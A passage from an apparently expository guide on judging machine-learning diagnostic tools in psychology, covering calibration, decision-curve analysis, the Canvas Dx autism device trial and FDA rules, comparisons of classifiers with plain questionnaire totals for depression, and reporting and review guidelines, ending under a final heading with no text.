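Suppose the forest's vote shares take only four values, and that each matches the share of people who are depressed in a sample where half of them are. The developers then interview 4,000 clinic patients, of whom 10% are depressed:

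| Vote share | Patients | Depressed at interview | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,268 | 19 | 0.6% |
| 25% | 140 | 5 | 3.6% |
| 75% | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| 95% | 532 | 361 | 68% |

Sensitivity and specificity are both still 94% here, and the tool still ranks people correctly, but its probabilities are badly wrong. A patient given a 75% probability of depression actually has a 25% chance of being depressed. The correction is simple because only the prevalence has changed. The odds of depression were 1 to 1 in the first sample and are 1 to 9 in the clinic, so dividing the odds for each vote share by nine gives the observed figures. In real data, other things usually change too, and developers have to estimate the correction from new patients.

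Good calibration isn't enough on its own. A web page that showed every patient "10%" would be perfectly calibrated in this clinic, where 10% of patients have the condition, but it would be useless because it wouldn't distinguish those patients from the rest.

### Is it better than interviewing everyone, or no one?

Decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, combines prevalence, accuracy and costs in one figure. It starts from the threshold probability, t, the chance of depression at which a full interview would be only just worth having. Someone who would accept nine unnecessary interviews to find one depressed person has a threshold of 10%. The net benefit of a tool is then:

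net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people tested, and t / (1 − t) converts false alarms into the same units as cases found. At a threshold of t = 10%, each false alarm offsets one-ninth of a found case. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 people for the example tool at 2% prevalence. Interviewing nobody always has a net benefit of 0.

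| Threshold | Interview those flagged | Interview everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.2 | 10.1 |
| 5% | 15.7 | −31.6 |
| 10% | 12.3 | −88.9 |
| 30% | −6.4 | −400 |

At a threshold of 10%, using the tool is worth as much as finding 12.3 depressed people per 1,000 with no false alarms. At 30%, it does more harm than good, because only 24% of the people it flags are depressed. A decision curve plots these figures across thresholds. For a tool that reports probabilities, analysts also move the cut-off to match each threshold, so poor calibration lowers the curve.

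The method can't determine what threshold someone should use. It also leaves out the time an assessment takes, which is negligible for a 20-item questionnaire but not for a tool that needs home videos and a clinician.

### Canvas Dx and its missing results

In June 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised such a tool, Canvas Dx, which helps clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to 5 years. Cognoa, the company behind the parents' app in the last section, makes it. The algorithm combines a questionnaire for the parent or carer, a trained analyst's ratings of two short home videos, and a questionnaire for the child's clinician. It produces a number between 1 and 6. The result is "positive" above an upper threshold and "negative" below a lower one. Between the two thresholds, the device gives no answer, which Cognoa calls "indeterminate".

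Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*, ran a double-blind trial of the device at 14 American sites, with 425 children whose parent or clinician was worried about their development. One specialist examined each child, and another reviewed the medical history and a video of the examination. When they disagreed, as they did about 21% of the children, a third specialist settled the diagnosis. The test was demanding because 263 of the 303 non-autistic children had another developmental or behavioural condition.

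| Device result | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The reported sensitivity is 98.4%, or 63 of the 64 autistic children who received a result. The device gave no result for the other 58, so it identified 63 of the 122 autistic children in the trial, or 52%.

Which figure is fairer depends on what a clinician does after an indeterminate result:

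| Treatment of indeterminate results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the headline figures | 98.4% | 78.9% |
| Treated as negative | 51.6% | 95.0% |
| Treated as positive, so the child goes to a specialist | 99.2% | 18.5% |

Megerian and colleagues also give the 51.6% and the 18.5%, but as a pair, and describe them as the result of removing the indeterminate category. This understates the device's accuracy, because both figures would be that low only if every forced answer were wrong. Tossing a coin for the 290 children would give a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 57%.

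The predictive values avoid this problem because they cover only children who got an answer. A positive result was right for 63 of 78 children (81%) and a negative one for 56 of 57 (98%). But both values depend on the prevalence of autism, which was 29% in this trial. The device gave a positive result to 52% of autistic children and 5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 10.4. At the same rates, a positive result would be right about 54% of the time if only 10% of the children were autistic. The figure might be higher in a group with more typically developing children, because none of the trial's 40 such children had a false positive.

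Prevalence affected how often positive results were right even within the trial. A positive result was right for 51 of 58 boys (88%) but only 12 of 20 girls (60%). Megerian and colleagues report no difference between the sexes because the confidence intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. Most of the observed difference arises because a smaller proportion of the girls were autistic. If autism had been as common among the girls as among the boys, and the girls' error rates had stayed the same, about 83% of the girls' positive results would have been right. Clinicians should still be more cautious about a positive result in a girl.

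### The argument over withholding results

A program should be allowed to withhold a result when it is uncertain, just as clinicians can say they don't know. Megerian and colleagues argue that withholding uncertain results prevents mistakes and directs difficult cases to specialists. Only about 1% of autistic children in the United States are diagnosed in primary care, and families can wait up to 18 months for a specialist. If the device settled even a third of cases, everyone would wait less.

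The evidence that the device gives indeterminate results to the children who are hard to diagnose is weaker than it looks. Megerian and colleagues emphasise that 91% of the children with indeterminate results had at least one neurodevelopmental condition, but the proportion was the same among all the children in the trial. Among autistic children, the examining specialist was "completely certain" of the diagnosis for 64% of those with indeterminate results and 71% of those with positive results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Children with ADHD, however, were slightly more likely than average to get an indeterminate result (75% compared with 68%).

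Critics of the autism diagnosis app object more to how clinicians might use it than to the principle behind it. In The Transmitter's *Green light for diagnostic autism app raises questions, concerns* (2021), the psychologist Catherine Lord warned that it "may cause more harm than help". Lord co-created the ADOS, which such tools would partly replace, but the other critics also had doubts. Matthew Goodwin of Northeastern University worried that if the app missed a child's autism, the parents might not seek another evaluation. He had seen no evidence that it was cheaper or more accurate than the standard assessment. Stephen Sheinkopf of Brown University thought it could serve as a second-stage screen but was cautious about using it as a formal diagnostic test.

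Sheinkopf's position fits the trial best. A negative result was almost always right, and a positive one was right often enough to justify starting the next step without delay. Withholding a result from the other children is defensible as long as they actually see a specialist. Those children included 58 with autism, whose families had answered the questions and filmed the videos but were still waiting for a diagnosis.

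### What the FDA required

Cognoa and the FDA agreed before the trial that the predictive value had to be above 65% for a positive result and above 85% for a negative one. The company tuned the two thresholds on its training data, using cross-validation to keep the predictive values above those minimums. It fixed the thresholds before testing, so they were not chosen on the test data. The lower ends of the trial's confidence intervals, 70% and 91%, were also above the minimums.

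According to Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, the trial also had to measure how many children got no result, but the summary gives no upper limit on that number. Without a limit, a developer can usually raise both predictive values by having the tool give results for only the easiest cases. A reviewer should never accept predictive values without the share of people who got a result.

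The FDA (2022) also published a final order that sets requirements for every later device of this kind. Developers must test the device under the conditions in which people will use it, and report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values against a reference diagnosis. They must describe the algorithm in detail, assess cybersecurity, and show that the intended users can operate the device correctly. They must also explain on the label how they chose the cut-offs and state that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic. These rules also apply to EarliPoint, another autism aid, which the FDA cleared in the same class in March 2026.

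A false positive can lead to unsuitable treatment and delay the correct diagnosis, while a false negative can delay treatment for autism. In the decision summary copied by Innolitics, the FDA judged these risks acceptable, partly because there was only one false negative and partly because children with false positives might still benefit from autism therapies. The second reason is plausible for this trial, where all 15 children with false positives had another developmental condition, but it wouldn't apply to healthy children. The FDA also expected an indeterminate result to prompt further testing and referral, which the trial didn't examine.

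In April 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared another filing, K243558, without new clinical testing. The filing describes the device as identical to the 2021 one and adds a plan for future changes. Cognoa may now adjust the thresholds, retrain the model on new data and add questions without a new filing, provided it follows the plan's procedures for checking performance. This is sensible for software that should improve, but each change makes the 2022 trial weaker evidence about the current device. One threshold change, which Sollis and colleagues date to 2023, produced more definite results. A reviewer therefore needs to know which version a study tested and which version a clinic would get.

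### Canvas Dx in use

*Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review of FDA-authorised products, describes Canvas Dx's results as improved when clinicians prescribed it in practice. Among 254 children prescribed the device, it gave a definite answer for 63%, about twice the share in the trial, and 92% of its positive results were right, compared with 81% in the trial.

Prevalence can explain the second improvement. About 55% of these children were autistic, compared with 29% in the trial. The device gave a positive result to 110 of the 139 autistic children and 9 of the 115 others, a likelihood ratio of about 10.1, almost the same as before. At 55% prevalence, the trial's rates would have given a PPV of 93%. The device identified a larger share of autistic children than in the trial, 79% instead of 52%, but it also wrongly flagged a larger share of the others. Both changes would be expected if it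 withheld fewer results.

The reference standard was also weaker. The specialists didn't know the device's results, but they diagnosed the children without examining them, using the same questionnaires and videos as the device. They and the algorithm could therefore easily make the same mistakes.

*Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in primary care, the device gave 42 of 80 children a definite result and clinicians agreed with all 42. The clinicians had seen the result before making their diagnosis, which could have inflated the agreement (criterion contamination). Only two of the 42 results were negative, so the specificity of 100% is based on two children.

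Sohl and colleagues also report that diagnosis took 39 days on average, when nearby specialist centres had waits of 180 to 264 days. The shorter wait benefits families, but it can't be credited to the device alone, because the clinicians had already trained to diagnose autism themselves and the study had no comparison group assessed without the device. Only three of the seven clinicians agreed that the device saved them time.

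*Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026), the most recent study, has similar problems. It followed 28 children at a hospital clinic in Washington, 19 of them autistic. Specialists judged 16 of the device's 17 positive results and 4 of its 5 negative results to be correct, but they again knew the results when they judged them. One clinician commented that the device confirmed diagnoses without necessarily changing them.

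Canvas Dx now labels each indeterminate result as a low, moderate or high likelihood of autism. Resnik and colleagues report that in the data used to develop these labels, 5%, 25% and 35% of the children in the three groups were autistic. Among the 254 children in practice, the figures were 13%, 33% and 56%. The groups were small, with only 16 children in the highest, but higher prevalence would produce this pattern. A child with a "low" result might therefore have a 5% chance of being autistic in one clinic and a 13% chance in another.

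## Does it do better than adding up the answers?

Even if the example tool is accurate enough for a clinic, the clinic could simply add up the 20 answers instead. Incremental validity is what a measure adds to a simpler or already available one. If the forest adds no accuracy beyond the plain total, the clinic is better off with the total, because anyone can check it by hand.

### A fair comparison

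The developers would have to score the same patients in several ways and compare each score with the same blinded interviews. Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What a gain would show |
|---|---|
| Plain total of the 20 answers against the PHQ-9 | The new items are better than the old ones |
| Logistic regression against the plain total | Some items deserve more weight than others |
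| Random forest against logistic regression | Combinations of answers carry extra information |

The simpler scores need the same preparation as the forest. If the developers choose the forest's cut-off on their training data, they should choose the total's cut-off on the same data.

They also need a confidence interval for the difference, which depends on how often the two methods disagree. Suppose the forest classifies 850 of 1,000 patients correctly and the plain total 840. If only the forest is right for 20 patients and only the total for 10, the forest's advantage is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 2.1. If the counts are 70 and 60 instead, the interval runs from −1.2 to 3.2. Testing the two methods on separate groups of 1,000 would widen it to between −2.2 and 4.2.

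### Why the total is hard to beat

Items on a depression scale overlap, so changing their weights makes little difference to the score. If nine items have equal variance and all correlate 0.5 with each other, giving three of them triple weight and another three double weight produces a score that still correlates 0.99 with the plain total.

A forest can also use combinations of answers, for example by giving poor sleep more weight in someone who feels guilty. But single answers are noisy, and combinations like this are noisier. If 60% of the variation in each of two unrelated answers reflects real differences between people, only about 36% of the variation in their product does. Twenty items form 190 pairs, and 100 depressed patients are far too few to show which pairs matter.

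Medical prediction in general shows the same pattern. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, collected 282 comparisons of the two methods from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero, give or take about 0.03 in AUC. In the other 137, which were more prone to bias, machine learning did better on average, by roughly the difference between an AUC of 0.75 and one of 0.81.

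A later study made nearly the comparison that the example tool needs. Terhorst, Sander and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the predictive power of depression screenings using machine learning*, used 1,030 assessments from two trials of an online depression treatment. Each assessment included a SCID interview, the PHQ-9 and two scales that clinicians fill in, the HAM-D-17 and the QIDS-16. For each questionnaire they trained 261 candidate models on three-quarters of the assessments, then tested the best one on the rest:

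| Questionnaire | AUC of plain total | AUC of best model | Difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 0.818 | 0.832 | 0.014 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| HAM-D-17 | 0.873 | 0.876 | 0.003 (−0.02 to 0.03) |
| QIDS-16 | 0.900 | 0.935 | 0.035 (0.02 to 0.05) |

The model's improvement over the PHQ-9 total score is statistically significant but useless in practice. At the chosen cut-offs, the model and the ordinary total of 10 or more each detected 79% of depressive episodes, and 49% of the people flagged by each method were depressed.

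The gain is larger for the QIDS-16, where the best model was a logistic regression. The scale's official scoring counts only the worst of its four sleep items, so a model given every item can use information the official score leaves out. Part of the improvement came from moving the cut-off. Balanced accuracy was 79% at the usual cut-off, 82% at a cut-off refitted to the sample, and 87% with the model.

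The same psychologists rated the QIDS-16 and made the SCID diagnosis, so the ratings and the labels were not independent. The 1,030 assessments also came from at most 505 people. Unless Terhorst and colleagues kept each person's assessments together when they split the data, the models were tested on some of the people they were trained on.

### Decision trees for the PHQ-9

Two people can reach the same PHQ-9 total with very different symptoms, which is a good reason to use a method that looks at individual answers. Colledani, Anselmi and Robusto (2023), in *Machine learning-decision tree classifiers in psychiatric assessment*, tried a single decision tree on 2,205 members of a Japanese web panel. The 1,042 "cases" were people who reported a current diagnosis of, or treatment for, major depression. The other 1,163 reported no current psychiatric disorder, though 509 had had one before. Nobody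 was interviewed for the study, so its labels have much the same weakness as the example tool's.

| Method | People classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Tree, tested on its own training data | 1,655 (75%) |
| Tree, cross-validated | 1,558 (71%) |
| Total of 9 or more | 1,558 (71%) |
| Total of 10 or more | 1,552 (70%) |
| Stricter DSM-style rule | 1,528 (69%) |

Under cross-validation, the tree classified six more people correctly than the usual cut-off and the same number as a cut-off of 9. The paper's significance tests nevertheless use the 75% in the first row. Colledani and colleagues defend this by saying that they also chose the cut-off of 9 using the whole sample. But 2,205 people are plenty for choosing a single number well, whereas a tree has many branches to fit, and this one classified 97 fewer people correctly when tested on people it hadn't been trained on.

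The tree does save questions, using three on average. The first is about sleep. Someone who reports little trouble sleeping is next asked about suicidal thoughts, and if they report none, the tree classifies them as not depressed. A person could therefore get this result without answering a question about either core symptom of depression, low mood or loss of interest.

*Shortening and Personalizing Psychodiagnostic Assessments with Decision Tree-Machine Learning Classifiers* (Colledani, Robusto and Anselmi, 2024), a follow-up on the same data, reports that adding age and gender to the inputs improved the classification. There is reason to be wary of that gain, because about 54% of the men in the sample were cases, compared with 42% of the women, although depression is usually more common in women. A tree trained on these people could learn to treat being male as a sign of depression because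 of how the panel was sampled.

### Four questions in under a minute

*The Computerized Adaptive Diagnostic Test for Major Depressive Disorder (CAD-MDD)* (Gibbons, Hooker and colleagues, 2013) uses a better reference standard, the SCID. The researchers gave 88 depression items to 656 people, 134 of whom had major depression by that standard. They trained a random forest on the answers, used it to generate a very large artificial data set, and fitted a single decision tree to approximate the forest. People answer four questions on average and never more than six, which takes about 46 seconds.

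| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| CAD-MDD, before cross-validation | 95% | 87% |
| CAD-MDD, cross-validated | 94% | 82% |
| PHQ-2 (first two PHQ-9 items), total of 3 or more | 86% | 86% |
| PHQ-9, total of 10 or more | 85% | 79% |
| PHQ-9, strict rule that also requires impairment | 70% | 91% |

The abstract compares the first row with the last and concludes that the new test "dramatically increased sensitivity". The fairest comparison is between the second row and the third. At those rates, the CAD-MDD would find about 11 more cases than the PHQ-2 among all 656 people and raise about 21 more false alarms. Lowering the PHQ-2's cut-off might have had a similar effect. The two tests' similar performance isn't surprising, because the first two questions in both of the paper's sample sessions are about feeling depressed and losing interest, the two topics the PHQ-2 covers.

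The PHQ-9 figures may not all come from the full sample. Gibbons and colleagues report that 81% of the strict rule's positive results and 84% of its negative ones were correct. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 91%, that would require about 36% of the group to be depressed, but only 20% of the full sample were.

In a letter, *CAD-MDD* (Carroll, 2014), the psychiatrist Bernard Carroll argued that only 22% of the test's positive results would be right at the 5% prevalence typical of primary care, compared with the 66% in the paper. He also objected that 397 of the 656 participants were controls whom the researchers had screened to exclude recent psychiatric problems and depressive symptoms. There were 68 false positives before cross-validation. If nearly all of these came from the roughly 125 patients without major depression, specificity was about 50% in that group, the people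 a clinic most needs to distinguish from depressed patients. Carroll earned royalties from other depression scales, and several of the test's developers had a stake in the company marketing it.

Later evidence from primary care mostly supports the critics. Among 271 patients at one clinic, 31 of whom had major depression according to the SCID, the CAD-MDD had an AUC of 0.85, the PHQ-9 had 0.84 and the PHQ-2 had 0.76. With only 31 cases, each AUC could be off by about 0.09, so either the CAD-MDD or the PHQ-9 could still be modestly better than the other. *Prospective Assessment of Depression and Anxiety Trajectories Among Emergency Department Patients* nevertheless justifies using the CAD-MDD by quoting the original figures of 95% and 87% against 70% and 91%.

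### Would hundreds of questions help?

An algorithm might do better with a longer questionnaire, which gives it more information. The Delta study at the University of Cambridge tried this with an online questionnaire of 635 questions. The questionnaire skips questions that don't apply, and Benacek, Lawal and colleagues report in *Identification of Predictors of Mood Disorder Misdiagnosis and Subsequent Help-Seeking Behavior* that people answered 284 on average. Afterwards, 924 of them took a CIDI interview by telephone.

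*Toward an Extended Definition of Major Depressive Disorder Symptomatology* (2021) used 204 of these people to train random forests. The 64 cases reported a diagnosis of depression and had a current episode according to the CIDI. The 140 others had depressive symptoms but no diagnosis from either source. A forest using 36 symptoms of depression had an AUC of 0.89. Adding symptoms of anxiety, insomnia and other conditions raised it to 0.94, and keeping only the 33 most consistently useful symptoms raised it to 0.95. The 0.95 is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the 33 symptoms using the same 204 people.

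At its usual cut-off, the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 54%. The paper presents this as evidence that the PHQ-9 overdiagnoses depression, but it reports no AUC for the scale and no results at other cut-offs. A higher cut-off would have raised specificity, perhaps by a lot, so the comparison can't show how much the extra questions contributed.

The two groups also differed in anxiety. Of the 64 cases, 47 had generalised anxiety disorder on record, compared with 12 of the 140 others. A rule that classified everyone with that disorder as depressed and everyone else as not depressed would have been right for about 86% of these people. The forest that used 36 symptoms of depression was right for about 82%. Adding symptoms of anxiety was therefore bound to help in this sample, however closely they are related to depression elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that the extended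 model may simply reflect other disorders or greater severity.

The choice of cases also made the task easier. Benacek and colleagues found that self-reported diagnoses disagreed with the CIDI for 471 of the 924. Requiring both to agree gives cleaner labels, but it removes many of the people a doctor would find hardest to classify.

### Other reasons to prefer a classifier

A classifier that only matches the PHQ-9 could still be worth having if it covered more conditions. *Concise Comprehensive Assessment of Psychiatric Disorder Risks Using Machine Learning* describes cutting the 567-item MMPI to 100 items that cover ten conditions, each with an AUC of at least 0.85. The researchers trained the short version on 6,704 Chinese outpatients and checked it on two new groups of 928 and 484. Patients benefit from having 467 fewer questions to answer. But separate AUCs for each condition don't show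 that the test can distinguish one condition from another, since someone in great distress may score high on all ten.

TeleSage's SAGE-SR, a web questionnaire, covers 13 groups of disorders without machine learning. Experts wrote simple statements to match the SCID's questions, tested the wording on 50 patients and set the thresholds themselves (Brodey et al., 2018, *Rapid and Accurate Behavioral Health Diagnostic Screening*). Everyone answers 65 screening questions, and a high score for a disorder leads to more questions about it. The questionnaire takes clinic patients about 24 minutes, much less time than a SCID.

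Despite its careful wording, the SAGE-SR agreed very poorly with the SCID interview, especially on past disorders and bipolar depression. Song reports this in *Evaluating the Reliability and Concordance of Psychiatric Diagnostic Instruments*, using 182 records from a group of people with mood disorders. The diagnoses in the patients' health records agreed well with the SCID. Song traces the problem to differences in phrasing, branching and the period that the questions cover. The comparison on past disorders is a little unfair, because the 2018 version of the SAGE-SR covered only current episodes of depression and mania. The poor agreement on bipolar depression is more worrying, because it could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug.

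Individual answers should help most in separating similar disorders, because two conditions can produce the same total through different symptoms. The Japanese panel allows a small test of this. Colledani and colleagues had left out 625 people who reported psychiatric disorders other than depression, and they later ran the finished tree on them. It correctly classified 56.6% as not depressed, but misclassified more than 40% as depressed. For cut-offs on the total score, they report that 52.8% were correctly classified at 9 and 47.8% at 10. These two figures must be swapped, because a higher cut-off can't clear fewer people. With that correction, the tree did about four points better than the usual cut-off of 10.

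### Does a more accurate result help anyone?

People usually assume that detecting more cases of depression helps reduce depression. Randomised trials can test this by screening all participants and telling only some of them their results.

Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues (2024) tested feedback after online depression screening in Germany, in *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening (DISCOVER)*. They randomised 1,178 people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and had no known diagnosis of depression. One group got no feedback, another got a standard message with their result and advice on getting help, and a third got a message tailored to the person. Six months later, average scores had fallen by 3.4 points without feedback and 3.7 points with either message, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

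Löwe, Scherer and colleagues (2024) tested whether sharing depression screening results helps patients, in *Clinical effectiveness of patient-targeted feedback following depression screening in general practice (GET.FEEDBACK.GP)*. Among 1,030 patients who screened positive, depression scores fell by about 4.2 points when nobody received the result, 4.2 when only the doctor did, and 4.9 when both doctor and patient did. These differences weren't statistically significant, although a small benefit from telling patients remains possible.

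The PHQ-9's false positives may dilute the benefit of feedback, but not by enough to justify a new classifier. Perhaps half of the people above its cut-off don't have major depression, so feedback can't improve it. If feedback lowered scores by a full point on average and the whole benefit went to the half who were depressed, they would improve by two points, whereas clinicians usually look for a change of about five. Other obstacles would remain even with a perfect classifier, because some people already know that they are depressed, don't want treatment or can't get an appointment.

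In the trials, people who received no feedback still improved by three or four points. A company that gave its users their results and retested them six months later would see the same improvement and might credit its product.

Accuracy is still useful. If 10% of 1,000 patients are depressed, raising specificity from 85% to 90% spares 45 people an unnecessary interview, even if nobody recovers sooner. A classifier that reliably separated bipolar disorder from depression could change which drug a patient gets, and these trials didn't test that kind of result. Both trials were also in Germany, and feedback might do more in a clinic that offers treatment the same day.

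A trial of the example tool could be fairly small. In the second example at the start of this section, the forest and the plain total classified 130 of the 1,000 patients differently. The other 870 would get the same result from either method, so the researchers would need to randomise only the 130.

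## What can a review establish, and what needs a new study?

A randomised trial is worth running only once a tool has passed the earlier tests, and most reviewers never get that far. A clinic usually sends a psychologist the questions and a brochure and asks whether the tool is any good. What the psychologist can answer depends on the level of the review:

| Level of review | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
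|---|---|---|
| Reading the items and documents | Whether the items cover depression, where the labels came from, and whether the claims go beyond the evidence | How often the tool is right |
| Reanalysing the developers' data | Whether the accuracy figure holds up without leakage, careless answers or items that give away the label | Accuracy for people, or against diagnoses, that the data don't include |
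| Running a new study | Accuracy in one kind of setting, for one version of the tool | Whether using the tool makes patients better |

A reviewer can often reject a tool by reading alone. For example, Thabtah's app calculated its autism labels from the ten answers, and anyone who learned this could have dismissed the near-perfect accuracy figures without running any code.

Expert approval of a tool's questions is never enough to show that the tool is accurate. Suppose five clinicians approve all 20 of the example tool's items, and a programmer then swaps the two outputs by mistake, so that the tool calls depressed people healthy and healthy people depressed. Its accuracy falls from 94% to 6%, but the clinicians have no reason to change their ratings, because the questions are the same. Accuracy depends on how the random forest uses the answers, where the cut-off is and who is answering. "Developed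 with psychologists" on a brochure is therefore almost no evidence of how often the result is right.

Reanalysis also has a limit. In the example tool's data, labels and recruitment channels match one-to-one, so no statistical method can separate them.

### What to ask for, and in what order

The reviewer should ask for everything at once but check it in this order, because some failures make the later checks pointless:

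| Step | Request | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A written claim: who will use the tool, on whom, and to decide what | The developers can't state one |
| 2 | The rule that gave each person a label | Someone calculated the labels from the same answers, and the claim is about diagnosis |
| 3 | The exact items, answer options and skip rules | Some items reveal a diagnosis or treatment, until the developers retrain without them |
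| 4 | Recruitment records for each group, with places, dates, payment and exclusions | Cases and non-cases came through different channels |
| 5 | Raw answers with timings, device and account codes, including people the developers excluded | Accuracy collapses without duplicates and careless respondents |
| 6 | The training code and a list of every model tried | The developers chose items or settings using the test data |
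| 7 | The frozen model, meaning a file that nobody will change, with its cut-off and the date of each | The developers set the cut-off after seeing the test results |

The first four steps take perhaps a day and need no computing. A failure at step 2 or 4 means that the existing accuracy figure can't be interpreted, but it doesn't prove that the tool is bad. A week spent on calibration or on comparisons with a plain total would then be wasted, so the reviewer should go directly to designing a new study.

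Companies often refuse to hand over the model. For such cases, the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA) *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (2025) advises reviewers to sign a non-disclosure agreement and then state in the review that they relied on confidential material. For the written reports that many tests generate, it asks for at least three samples from different score profiles, even when the algorithm is secret. Three samples show some of the wording but almost nothing about the scoring, since there are about 1.1 trillion ways to answer the example tool's 20 items if each has four options.

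A reviewer who can't get the file can still test the tool from outside. As a precaution, the reviewer can submit the same 50 sets of answers before, during and after the study. If any result changes, the company has altered the tool and the study no longer describes a single version.

### What the guidance covers

Developers often say they followed a published guideline, so it helps to know what each guideline is for. Some guidelines list what researchers should report, and a study can follow them perfectly without producing any useful evidence.

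The main reporting guideline for prediction models is the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024). Its 27 items apply to any model that predicts a diagnosis or an outcome, whether it uses regression or machine learning. Researchers should report, among other things, how they arrived at the sample size, who assessed the outcome, how they kept the assessors blind, how they chose the thresholds, and where to find the protocol and the full model.

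The example tool's developers could comply with every item on the checklist without running a new study. They would report that the labels came from people's own accounts, that nobody was blinded and that they had prepared no protocol, which the checklist allows. Readers would find the weaknesses in the evidence much sooner, but the evidence would be no stronger. Collins and colleagues warn that the checklist is not meant for appraising quality. They also write that no prediction model is ever simply "validated", so it is worth asking anyone who uses the word where the model was tested, on whom and against what.

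STARD-AI (2025) is the equivalent guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, which compare a test's results with a reference standard. Its 2021 protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared without AI-specific reporting rules. Someone who trains a classifier and then tests it on patients may need both guidelines.

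Reviewers can judge the evidence itself with PROBAST+AI (2025), which assesses risk of bias. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it, the tool has 34 questions: 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both sets cover participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* explains that a bad rating in any of these areas puts the whole evaluation at high risk of bias. That rule seems right, because no analysis can make up for bad labels. The example tool would fail on its participants and its outcome, even without considering its random forest.

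A low risk of bias means an accuracy estimate is believable, whether it is high or low. PROBAST+AI also does not separately assess what a score means, so a tool that detects general distress could get a good rating if distress predicted the diagnosis well enough.

Measurement guidelines cover that gap but are weaker on machine learning. COSMIN, a set of international standards for health questionnaires, deals with content, reliability and sensitivity to change. It was designed for scales with a fixed scoring rule, so a reviewer has to look elsewhere for help with leakage or retraining. The main American guidance is AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. It requires evidence for each intended interpretation of a score and makes whoever uses the test responsible for judging whether that evidence fits their setting, so a clinic can't leave this entirely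 to the company. The latest English edition dates from 2014, and AERA and NCME were still consulting their members on a revision in 2026. Respondents to an earlier survey (*Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards*) had asked for the revision to cover AI and machine learning.

The EFPA model comes closest to what a questionnaire-based classifier needs. Version 5.0, from August 2025, replaced a 2013 version and explicitly covers tests that use machine learning. Reviewers should consider criterion contamination and cross-validation, and they rate each quality from 0 to 4 without averaging the ratings. If a quality critical to safe use gets 0 or 1, they should recommend the test only for research or for highly skilled experts in exceptional circumstances.

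Its numerical benchmarks are less helpful. An AUC of 0.90 or more counts as "excellent" and one of 0.65 as "adequate", so the example tool's 0.94 would earn the top rating for strength. A careful reviewer would override this rating because of the labels, but a hurried one might miss the problem. A single study of 100 to 200 people also counts as "adequate", but at 10% prevalence even 200 people would include only 20 who are depressed. If the tool flagged 17 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 64% to 95%.

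EFPA's advice on unreliable measures also understates the highest possible correlation between two scales. It gives 0.81 for scales that each have a reliability of 0.90, and 0.56 for scales that each have 0.75. The correct limits are 0.90 and 0.75, because the attenuation formula takes the square root of the product of the reliabilities, and EFPA omits the square root. A reviewer who relied on the printed figures would be too lenient, because a correlation of 0.45 looks stronger against a maximum of 0.56 than against 0.75.

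### The smallest adequate study

The example tool needs a new study, which no amount of rating can replace. The developers should first freeze the forest and its cut-off, deposit a dated copy with someone independent, and register the analysis. In the registration, they should specify the main result, list the PHQ-9 and the plain total as comparisons, and say how the analysis will handle people who skip items or refuse an interview. Otherwise they could try several analyses and report the most flattering.

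Researchers would then invite every adult who attends a few ordinary clinics between two fixed dates, so staff can't pick the obvious cases. Patients would answer the 20 items and the PHQ-9, and trained clinicians would give them a SCID within a few days.

Both interviewers and patients have to be blinded to the tool's result, so nobody should see it until the interview is over. Interviewers who know that the tool flagged someone may probe harder for symptoms and settle doubtful cases to match its result. Patients who see their result first may describe themselves to fit it. If an answer suggests a risk of suicide, however, a clinician outside the interviewing team has to see it and act at once.

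The sample size depends mostly on the number of depressed patients, because only they contribute to sensitivity. Suppose the researchers expect a sensitivity of 85%, about what the PHQ-9 achieves against semi-structured interviews, and want a 95% confidence interval of 5 percentage points either way:

cases needed = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² = 196

Finding 196 cases takes about 1,960 patients if 10% of patients are depressed, and 2,800 if 7% are. Specificity needs no separate calculation, because 1,960 patients would include 1,764 without depression, which is enough to estimate a specificity of 85% to within 2 points.

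Doubling the margin to 10 points cuts the requirement to 49 cases, or about 490 patients. A study that small can show that an advertised figure is wrong, though not that a tool is good enough. If the example tool flagged 35 of 50 depressed patients, its true sensitivity would probably be between 56% and 81%, and the developers could no longer claim 94%. A sensible plan would be to register a first stage of about 500 patients and stop there if the result is that bad.

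### Interviewing only some of the patients

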